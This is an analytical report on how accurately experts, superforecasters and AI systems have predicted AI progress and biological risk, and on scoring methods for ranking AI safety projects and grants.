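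The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is slightly below both medians, so it doesn't yet show that they were wrong. But the record had doubled in under three weeks, with more than seven months of the year left, while the experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months.

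People who already expected rapid progress predicted results on several benchmarks more accurately than others did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
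| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

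Some of the starting levels were already out of date. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, so the forecast of 40% implied a smaller rise than the table suggests. The respondents came mostly from the followers of one newsletter and its social media account. Those who expected human-level machines later than 2030 did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The overshoot on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to faults in the benchmark. OpenAI's audit of February 2026 examined 138 often-failed problems and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

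### Forecasts of biological risk

Benchmarks matter to safety testers mainly as signs of danger, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to link benchmark results to risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. For the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

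Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that o3 could already do it in April 2025. A tester who had relied on the forecasts would have delayed testing for a capability that o3 already had.

Taken literally, the experts' own figures then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet in a later FRI survey, the median forecast among 77 superforecasters and experts was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of the outbreak. The samples differed, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. The gap still suggests that a funder should ask forecasters again once a condition comes true, rather than rely on the old conditional estimate.

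The study also covered safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and a legal duty on makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. The more detailed scenario also required developers to keep the most capable models' parameters private. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. If that is roughly right, tests of the safeguards belong near the top of a priority list, alongside tests for the dangerous capability.

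However, nobody has observed this effect. It is a median opinion about a hypothetical world, and a single year's outcome can hardly test a forecast of 0.4%.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Another biological forecast missed in the opposite direction and was too high. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use several LLMs from the summer of 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the results with forecasts made beforehand. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Superforecasters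 came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, while virologists expected 30% and 40%, though the samples were too small to rank the groups of forecasters with confidence.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test, and overestimated how much it would help a beginner with lab work. After respondents saw the trial's results, their median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

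Robustness, meaning how well a system copes with inputs designed to fool it, also improved more slowly than forecast. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks. By June 2022, the best score on MATH was 50.3%, against a forecast of 12.7%. The best score on the robustness benchmark, which uses deliberately altered images, was 66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%. It was the only one of the four on which progress was slower than forecast. The miss was small, and one image benchmark can't show that safety research in general lags behind capabilities. But a funder who raised every forecast because of the MATH result would have made the robustness forecast less accurate.

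*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found a similar split in 69 resolved questions. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, they showed no bias either way. Prieto notes that some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress. One tracked a list of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

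Forecast dates for more general AI have moved both earlier and later. According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates on Metaculus's questions about "weak" and "strong" general AI fell over the years from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or around 2030. By late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on general AI showed October 2032 for the first general system. The earlier figure is rounded, so the date may have slipped by less than two years. Unlike the LiveCodeBench forecast, the earlier date can't yet be called an error, because the event hasn't happened and the later date could prove less accurate.

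Even a detailed forecast can be hard to grade. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, came with a graph of how long a coding task AI would be able to complete. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that METR's 80% horizon, the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the project's central model for that scenario, which makes the forecast almost exactly right. But the graph it originally published contained an error, and the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace shown there, which makes that version much too fast.

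### One large error, or the wrong method?

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations for the underestimates, based on conversations with researchers at FRI. One is that forecasters made a single large mistake. Capabilities in mathematics, reading and coding tend to improve together, so someone who underestimates general progress will underestimate all three.

The 2022 tournament shows how much it matters whether outcomes are independent. If its four AI outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening, which would be strong evidence against their forecasting. If the outcomes shared a single cause, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. That is still a poor result, but closer to one bad miss than four. On this view, forecasters should learn from the miss and expect their later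 estimates to be too high in some cases and too low in others.

The other explanation is that the method suits AI badly. Good forecasters usually start from a historical base rate, adjust it slightly, and distrust big theories. But one big theory has done rather well in AI: *scaling laws*, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Sarma and colleagues count both scaling laws and trends in computing power among the inputs with real predictive value. Someone extending these trends would have expected large gains where a forecaster looking at years of slow progress would not.

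Steinhardt's own forecasts offer a little support for this. In July 2022 he listed the likely sources of improvement on MATH and MMLU, such as larger models and better training data, and estimated how much each might add. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results a year later fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, close to the middle. Metaculus's crowd did slightly better, while the tournament's superforecasters appeared too pessimistic. But these are only two questions, and he made the forecasts after a large surprise on the same benchmarks, which would have led anyone to expect faster progress.

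The LiveCodeBench result surprised forecasters even after they had every chance to learn from earlier surprises, which is evidence against a single mistake. Forecasters also overestimated laboratory help and robustness, which is evidence against a general rule that AI always moves faster than people think. A sensible compromise is to start benchmark forecasts from the recent trend, but not to raise forecasts of practical effects automatically. Revenue fits this compromise poorly, because it is a practical effect and forecasters underestimated it by almost half.

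Astral Codex Ten's list of failures includes a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. It shouldn't count as a failure yet, because nobody can say the problem is solved until mathematicians have independently confirmed a proof.

Using AI systems as forecasters may not avoid the problem. FRI's researchers told the blog that instructing such a system to assume a fast-progress view just raises its estimates on every AI question, with no real attempt to work out what the view implies.

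### Does extinction have a base rate?

Forecasters who use benchmarks may choose a poor reference class. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no usable reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI. They reposted the essay more than two years later, saying that estimates of that risk had become no more rigorous.

They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a trusted theory, and subjective judgement. Induction needs a reference class, and those people have proposed include extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. They argue that none of these is informative about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build AI far more capable than themselves and whether they will lose control of it. Deduction works for asteroid strikes, where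 physics supplies much of the theory, but AI has no comparable theory.

Tetlock thinks even apparently unique events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, belong to useful reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider human extinction from AI far more unique than any such event. They object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify burdensome policies, such as restricting open-weight models, when officials can't explain to the people affected where the numbers came from. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel. They also accept that extinction forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

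In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about long-run risks. Short-run accuracy therefore can't yet show which group to believe when forecasts differ as widely as they did in the conditional trees study, where superforecasters put the risk at 0.25% and experts put it at 16.8%.

Starting probabilities are easier to base on evidence for narrower catastrophes such as bioterrorism, which has a small number of past attempts to draw on. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a model that uses historical cases, expert judgement and reference classes to turn capability test results into risk estimates.

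A funder who has decided to work on extinction can also avoid part of the objection. Suppose project A would cut the unknown probability of extinction, P, by 2% of its value, and an equally expensive project B would cut it by 1%. Their benefits are 0.02P and 0.01P, so A is twice as good as B whether P is 0.25% or 16.8%, and the funder can rank them without knowing P. Many choices within a safety budget look roughly like this.

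This stops working once the alternative addresses some other harm. If the probability of extinction is 0.25%, project A reduces it by 0.005 percentage points, and if it is 16.8%, by about 0.34. Anyone comparing project A with a project against ordinary cybercrime has to choose between figures that differ by a factor of 67. The same difficulty arises when an option has fixed drawbacks. Restricting open-weight models burdens their users equally however likely extinction is, so a government needs some idea of that likelihood to decide whether the restriction is worthwhile.

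Projects may also reduce different parts of the risk. Suppose the whole risk consists of people misusing AI and AI escaping human control. If A removes 2% of the misuse risk and B removes 1% of the risk of AI escaping control, A is better only if misuse accounts for more than a third of the total. People who disagree about P often disagree about that share too.

The relative estimates also need evidence. A forecaster who can't justify a 10% chance of extinction will usually find it just as hard to justify the claim that a research project would cut that chance by 2%. The ranking is better supported when people can measure the effect in an ordinary test, such as how many more jailbreak attempts a safeguard blocks, and when there is good reason to think that blocking them reduces the larger risk.

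## Which accuracy measures matter when only a few items can be chosen?

Once some forecasts have resolved, a funder can score the forecasters and decide whose forecasts to use next time. The usual scores measure how close someone's probabilities came to the outcomes, averaged over all items. But a tester who can run only three of ten tests mainly needs the right three ranked at the top, and a forecaster with a good average score may not rank them there.

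### Scoring a probability

The most common measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a reviewer believes that a project has probability q of succeeding but reports p. The reviewer's expected score is

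q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The reviewer can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only if the reported probability p equals the reviewer's belief q. Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if an honest report always has a better expected score than any other report. Without the squaring, the rule would lose this property. A reviewer who believed 30% would expect an average error of 0.42 by reporting 30% and only 0.30 by reporting zero.

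This protection applies only to the expected score. If the top forecaster wins a prize, exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of winning, because a bold forecast that happens to come true is more likely to take first place than an honest one. A reviewer who badly wants a project funded may also be willing to accept a worse score.

The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. It is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. Misreporting q as p adds KL(q, p) to the expected score, the same divergence that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used for its value of information. The logarithmic score distinguishes between small probabilities much more sharply than the Brier score does. If a dangerous failure occurs after one forecaster gave it 2% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.960 and 0.998),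 but their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 6.9. This makes the logarithmic score better for forecasts of rare disasters, but a forecaster who said 0% would get an infinite penalty, so a single careless answer can ruin a long record.

The Brier score also splits neatly into three parts. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, so that group k has nₖ forecasts of pₖ, and the event happened in a fraction oₖ of them. If o is the base rate across all n forecasts, then

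Brier score = Σ(nₖ/n)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/n)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty in the questions themselves, which no forecaster can change. Miscalibration is the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and discrimination measures how far the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. The funder Open Philanthropy scored 0.217 on its grant forecasts, with discrimination of only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25 (Prieto, 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). These figures imply miscalibration of about 0.004.

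### Picking three out of ten

Suppose a funder can pay for three of ten proposals. Three of the ten would succeed, but the funder doesn't know which. Forecaster A gives every proposal a 30% chance of success. Forecaster B gives 90% to each of the three that would succeed and 60% to each of the other seven.

A has better Brier (0.21 against 0.255) and logarithmic scores than B. But A's forecasts give the funder no way to choose, so three random picks would contain 0.9 successes on average, while B's top three all succeed.

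In the decomposition, A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its whole score is the uncertainty term, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. B has the most discrimination possible, 0.21, which cancels the uncertainty term, so its whole score of 0.255 is miscalibration.

Ranking measures ignore the probabilities and use only the order. *Rank correlation* compares the forecaster's order with the true one. It is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and it suits outcomes that come in degrees, such as how useful each project turned out to be. It is less suited to triage because mistakes at the bottom of the list count as much as mistakes at the top. For example, with ten projects that differ in usefulness, a forecaster who ranks the best three correctly but the other seven backwards has a rank correlation of 0.32. A forecaster who puts the true fourth, fifth and sixth on top,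 followed by the best three and then the rest in the correct order, has 0.67, but a funder who used that ranking to award three grants would miss all of the best three.

The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. The curve is the ROC curve, which plots the share of successes picked against the share of failures picked as the cut-off moves. AUC can be high even when the top of the list contains no successes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, which count as the successes here, and a forecaster ranks 50 safe systems first and then the ten dangerous ones. Each dangerous system still outranks 940 of the 990 safe ones, so the AUC is about 0.95, but a tester who examines only the top 50 systems finds none of the dangerous ones.

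*Precision at k* is the share of successes among the k highest-ranked items, so it ignores items beyond those the budget can cover. *Regret at k* is the value of the best item available minus the value of the best item chosen. It suits a funder who needs one robust unlearning method and would gain little from a second. If each success is worth 1 and each failure 0, three random picks from the ten proposals miss all three successes 29% of the time, so following A has an expected regret of 0.29.

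| Measure | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.255 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | undefined (all tied) | 1 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision at 3 | 0.3 expected | 1 |
| Regret at 3 (lower is better) | 0.29 expected | 0 |

### When the probabilities matter again

B's forecasts are a good guide only if the funder uses them solely to rank proposals. A funder who supported every proposal with at least a 50% chance of success would fund all ten using B's forecasts. A funder who used them to plan ahead would expect 6.9 successes from the ten but get three, which is exactly the total A's forecasts give.

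Differences in gain or cost cause the same problem. If one of the seven proposals that would fail had twice the potential gain of the others for the same money, it would rank first on B's figures, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is more than 0.9. Any ranking by expected gain per unit of budget therefore needs at least roughly calibrated probabilities. A list that combines several reviewers' forecasts needs them too, since one person's 60% may be another's 30%.

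Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If B's past 60% forecasts almost never came true, the funder can treat the next one as 5% and keep B's ranking. No such adjustment can correct A's ranking. But working out the adjustment takes a fair number of past cases, and ten proposals are far too few.

Medical statisticians have a measure for decisions that use a cut-off. In *decision curve analysis*, a doctor first chooses a threshold probability t at which a further procedure, such as a biopsy, becomes worthwhile. At a threshold of 10%, one cancer found is worth nine unnecessary biopsies. The *net benefit* of a forecasting method is then

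net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t).

The analyst calculates this over a range of thresholds and compares it with treating everybody and treating nobody.

The earlier screen of 1,000 AI systems flagged 9 dangerous systems and 99 safe ones. In the deployment example, holding a system back becomes worthwhile when its chance of being dangerous reaches 4.8%, which makes t/(1 − t) equal to 0.05. The screen's net benefit is therefore 0.009 − 0.099 × 0.05, or about 0.004 per system. This is equivalent to finding four dangerous systems per thousand with no false alarms. Holding back every system has a net benefit of −0.04, and holding back none has a net benefit of zero. Since each dangerous release avoided is worth 100, the screen gains the developer about 0.4 per system, which matches the value-of-information calculation. If the threshold were above about 8.3%,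 the losses from false alarms would exceed the gains from catching dangerous systems, and the developer would do better without the screen.

Net benefit also penalises B's overly high forecasts at thresholds where they lead to bad selections. At a 50% threshold, B's forecasts select all ten proposals, for a net benefit of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while A's select none and score zero. At a 70% threshold, B's forecasts select only the three successes and score 0.3, while A's still score zero. However, a funder with a fixed budget can't always act on everything above the threshold. When it can't, it needs a measure based on the number of items it can afford.

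### A triage system with daily results

Software security has had such measures, and the data to use them, for several years. Researchers published more than 25,000 new vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) in 2022, while the typical company fixed about 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. Many companies choose which flaws to fix by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that sensors around the internet will record an attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes EPSS scores daily for free.

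Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, describe version 3 and judge it by three quantities. *Effort* is the share of all vulnerabilities that a rule selects. *Coverage* is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that it catches, and *efficiency* is the share of its selections that attackers went on to exploit, which is precision at k under another name. The three are linked:

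efficiency = coverage × base rate / effort.

The researchers trained the model on data up to the end of October 2022, fixed its forecasts on 1 December, and compared them with attacks over the next 30 days. About 4% of the vulnerabilities were attacked in that period.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
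| Has an attack module in Metasploit, a hacking toolkit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| EPSS version 3, score of 36% or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| EPSS version 3, larger budget | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CVSS severity of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |

At 15% effort, an efficiency of 24.1% is close to the maximum. Only 4% of vulnerabilities are exploited, too few to fill the 15% selected, so even a perfect ranking would reach only about 27%. An agency should calculate this ceiling before judging its forecasters. A simple rule of selecting vulnerabilities for which Metasploit includes an attack beat the official list on both coverage and efficiency.

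Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162 and call it very low. Predicting the 4% base rate for every vulnerability would have scored about 0.04, so the model removes roughly 60% of the error, which is good but much less impressive than 0.0162 sounds. They measured ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots efficiency against coverage, because ROC curves can mislead when the outcome is rare. The model scored 0.78 and CVSS scored 0.05, compared with the base rate of 0.04 for a random order.

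FIRST began publishing scores from version 5 of EPSS, the latest, on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an announcement from the model's developer, Empirical Security, reports a ranking score of 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data from 4 May and about 0.025 for random guessing. These scores can't be compared with version 3's 0.78 because the vulnerabilities, attack records and base rate had changed. The company does not report version 5's coverage or efficiency. For version 4, Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the model with fixing everything rated 7 or higher for severity. Both rules caught about three-quarters of exploited vulnerabilities, but the severity rule took 50.7% effort with 6% efficiency, while version 4 took 6% effort with 47% efficiency.

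These are the developer's own figures, and outsiders can't fully check them because, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, FIRST doesn't share the model's data or code. Outsiders can still test the published scores, and Martinuz and Ceravolo did so for version 4 in *Ties at the Top* (2026). They reconstructed what each score had been 30 days after a vulnerability's publication, let each system choose 5% of the vulnerabilities, and counted how many of those the US government added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

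EPSS and CVSS each chose 1,919 of the 38,368 vulnerabilities published between mid-March and December 2025. EPSS caught 16 of the 40 that the government later listed, and CVSS caught 5. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4. In both periods, more than half of the vulnerabilities the government listed were among neither system's choices. These results look much weaker than the developer's, partly because official listings are far rarer than recorded attempts and the researchers left out vulnerabilities that the government had already listed when the choice was made.

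Ties cause a further problem, because CVSS scores have only one decimal place and thousands of vulnerabilities share a score of 9.8. In the 2025 data, a tie-breaking rule that put the earliest publication first filled 1,678 of the 1,919 CVSS places. Martinuz and Ceravolo therefore calculate the best and worst results that other tie-breaks could have produced. CVSS could have caught between 3 and 9 in 2025, still well short of 16. In early 2026 it could have caught between 1 and 5, so a different tie-break could have put EPSS ahead. Forecaster A is the extreme case, with all ten proposals tied. Panels that rate grant proposals from 1 to 5 will also get ties, and should decide in advance how to break them, preferably at random so that they can learn from the results.

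EPSS supplies only one of the three numbers in a prioritisation model, the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited. Users have to add the gain and the cost themselves, because EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do to a particular company. Its greatest advantage over anything in AI safety is the number of outcomes available to test its predictions. Empirical Security counts about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities every month, which gives EPSS's developers many chances to find errors.

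### How long a track record must be

A funder comparing two forecasters usually has far fewer outcomes. Let d be the difference between their Brier scores on a single question, and suppose it has a standard deviation of 0.15. After n independent questions, the 95% interval around the average difference extends 1.96 × 0.15/√n on each side. For an observed gap of 0.01, the interval excludes zero only when

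n > (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)²,

which is about 860 questions. A gap of 0.02 needs about 220 and a gap of 0.05 about 35. Even these numbers are optimistic for anyone planning a comparison. If the true gap is 0.01, a test with 860 questions will detect it only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 1,760.

Precision at k, the share of the k chosen items that succeed, also takes a long record to estimate, because only the chosen items count. If 40% of one forecaster's picks succeed and 30% of another's do, each needs about 173 independent picks before the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. At three picks per funding round, that takes 58 rounds.

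Questions about AI carry less information than their number suggests, because a year of fast progress can resolve many of them in the same direction. If the score differences on pairs of questions have an average correlation of r, then n questions carry as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 860 questions are equivalent to about 90 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 100. Spreading the questions over several years and unrelated topics reduces the correlation, while adding a tenth mathematics benchmark doesn't help much.

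Leaderboards in AI forecasting often use far fewer questions. The survey on AI progress in 2025 described earlier, for example, had 421 respondents but only a handful of measures. If 421 equally skilled people answered seven independent yes-or-no questions, and each person's score varied from question to question by the same 0.15, the winner's average would typically be about 0.17 better than their shared true skill by luck alone. That is 17 times the gap that takes 860 questions to establish. With correlated questions, the people at the top may be those whose general view of AI suited that year. A high place on such a list is a reason to ask someone for more forecasts, but a weak reason to base funding decisions on that person's forecasts.

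### Where AI forecasters stand

AI systems can answer thousands of questions, so they can build long track records faster than people. FRI runs the main comparison, ForecastBench, which uses market questions from prediction platforms and dataset questions generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts, so developers can't train on them.

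The gap between AI and top human forecasters has closed quickly. In an earlier update, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081. A simple extrapolation suggested that AI would match them in late 2026. When Metaculus (2026) launched its own benchmark, FutureEval, in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead, but Metaculus projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

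Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with searches for recent news. It was also the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. On a preliminary table covering only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

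"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. A short or noisy record would produce the same kind of result even if a real gap existed. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a study that compared an AI system with the market consensus on 64 markets, which the study's researchers said were too few to separate the two. With a standard deviation of 0.15, 64 independent questions can reveal only gaps of about 0.037 or more.

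ForecastBench's human forecasts are also old. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an obvious interest, makes the 2024 baseline its main complaint in *Not So Fast*. Its earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), pointed out that superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better. Cassi's July result weakens the objection about market questions, but the complaint about the baseline stands until FRI publishes the new round.

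Forecasters answering ForecastBench's market questions see the current market price, so they could copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 entries in August and found that 442 had scored worse than the price they were given. None beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A good score on these questions may therefore depend heavily on the market price, and there is no liquid market on whether a particular unlearning method will survive attack.

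AI systems have also competed directly with people. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Everyone forecast the same season's events, so this comparison avoids the problem of the old baseline. But the human entrants competed for shares of only $5,000, and software can probably check the news for every question far more often than a volunteer would. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests, though he now thinks AI agents are close to human performance.

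The evidence is good enough to use AI systems as a cheap source of first estimates on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten says the old alternative, hiring a team of superforecasters, costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, which is too expensive and slow for sorting a few hundred small proposals. It is much less clear that AI systems' forecasting skill extends to AI safety, where both they and people have underestimated progress. Many of the useful questions in AI safety are also conditional, and AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year ago.

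A funder would also want to know what share of the few items an AI system ranks highest turn out to be the right ones. Neither the parity claim on ForecastBench nor a place in the Metaculus Cup shows this, but FRI could calculate this share, known as precision at k, from forecasts it already has. It could start with groups of similar questions, such as which of 50 economic indicators will rise, and check whether the systems with the best Brier scores are also best at picking five that will rise.

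## Can forecasts tell which AI safety projects deserve funding?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety work, is one of the few funders to publish how its own forecasts turned out. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to their write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in at least two European countries besides Britain by a certain date. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or false. The Brier score of 0.217 and the discrimination of 0.037 mentioned earlier are for these 743. The table below groups Prieto's figures into five bands.

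| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 15 | 17% |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 44 | 33% |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 133 | 53% |
| Over 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 151 | 67% |
| Over 80% | 49 | 39 | 80% |
| All | 743 | 382 | 51% |

Of the 49 predictions given a probability above 80%, 39 (80%) came true, compared with 51% of all predictions. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 66% and 89%. Only 5 of the 8 predictions given a probability above 90% came true. Still, the forecasts clearly contain some information. When a true prediction and a false one are picked at random, the true one had the higher probability about 71% of the time, counting pairs in the same ten-point band as half.

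That is respectable for forecasts that mostly took seconds or minutes to make. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, had a Brier score of about 0.21. Metaculus's community averaged 0.150 on yes-or-no questions. Both groups answered very different questions from Open Phil's staff, so the comparison is rough. Practice doesn't seem to have helped the staff much, since *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), a set of workshop slides, reports no sign that they were becoming more accurate over time.

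### Staff wrote the questions and marked the answers

None of this shows that the money went to the best grants. Staff usually scored their own predictions, because they were the funder's main contacts with the grantees. They could therefore pick easy questions, or give themselves the benefit of the doubt on vague ones, without meaning to. One published prediction was an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew the grant, an outcome that the forecaster can help bring about.

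Also, 602 of the 1,345 predictions that had come due had not been scored as true or false. Staff had set aside 115 of these, for instance because the wording was too vague or checking would have taken too long. The other 487 were overdue for scoring, mostly because staff wait to score an active grant's predictions until they consider renewing it. The 743 scored predictions are therefore not a random sample.

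A bigger difficulty is that most published examples are milestones, such as hiring analysts within three months, which a project can reach without doing much good. Prieto acknowledges in the slides that good foresight doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an event's probability is unrelated to its importance.

The figures also mix AI safety with animal welfare, vaccine trials and other causes. Forecasts in about a quarter of the funder's focus areas did no better than a constant forecast of 50%, and Prieto doesn't identify those areas. The funder logged predictions only for grants it approved, so nobody can use the record to compare approved grants with rejected ones.

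It isn't clear that the forecasts influenced many grants. When a reader of the forum version, also called *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, asked how the forecasts affected decisions, Prieto replied that he wasn't sure, and that he thought of them as one piece of evidence among several. A safety funder would presumably most like to foresee bad outcomes, but Prieto also reported that only 2% of the predictions were about these, too few to test whether staff were optimistic.

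A larger test should be possible by now. In March 2022 another 1,448 predictions had not yet come due. Only 13% of all predictions had a horizon of four or more years, so more than 1,000 of those 1,448 should have come due since. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still make such predictions, but it doesn't seem to have published newer figures, and its copy of Prieto's post still has the ones from 2022.

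Outsiders could help with some of the forecasting. GiveWell (2024), which mostly funds global health work, began posting some of its grant forecasts on Metaculus so that the public could make their own, and offered $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress Forecasting* (2024) proposes making forecasts part of grant review. Reviewers would forecast whether a project will reach a milestone and estimate the social impact if it does, which gives an expected value for each proposal. Programme officers could later check the milestone forecasts against what happened, but the impact estimates would be much harder to check.

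Prieto's team was trying something similar in 2022, with colleagues suggesting the questions. He expected it to be hard to expand because writing a good question about a grant takes a lot of background knowledge, most of it confidential, and the investigators have little time to pass it on.

### How well do expert reviewers predict results?

Research funders rely more often on reviewers' scores than on probabilities, and medical research has enough past grants to test whether those scores predict a grant's results. In an analysis of more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), better review scores were associated with higher productivity, measured by citations of the papers that each grant supported.

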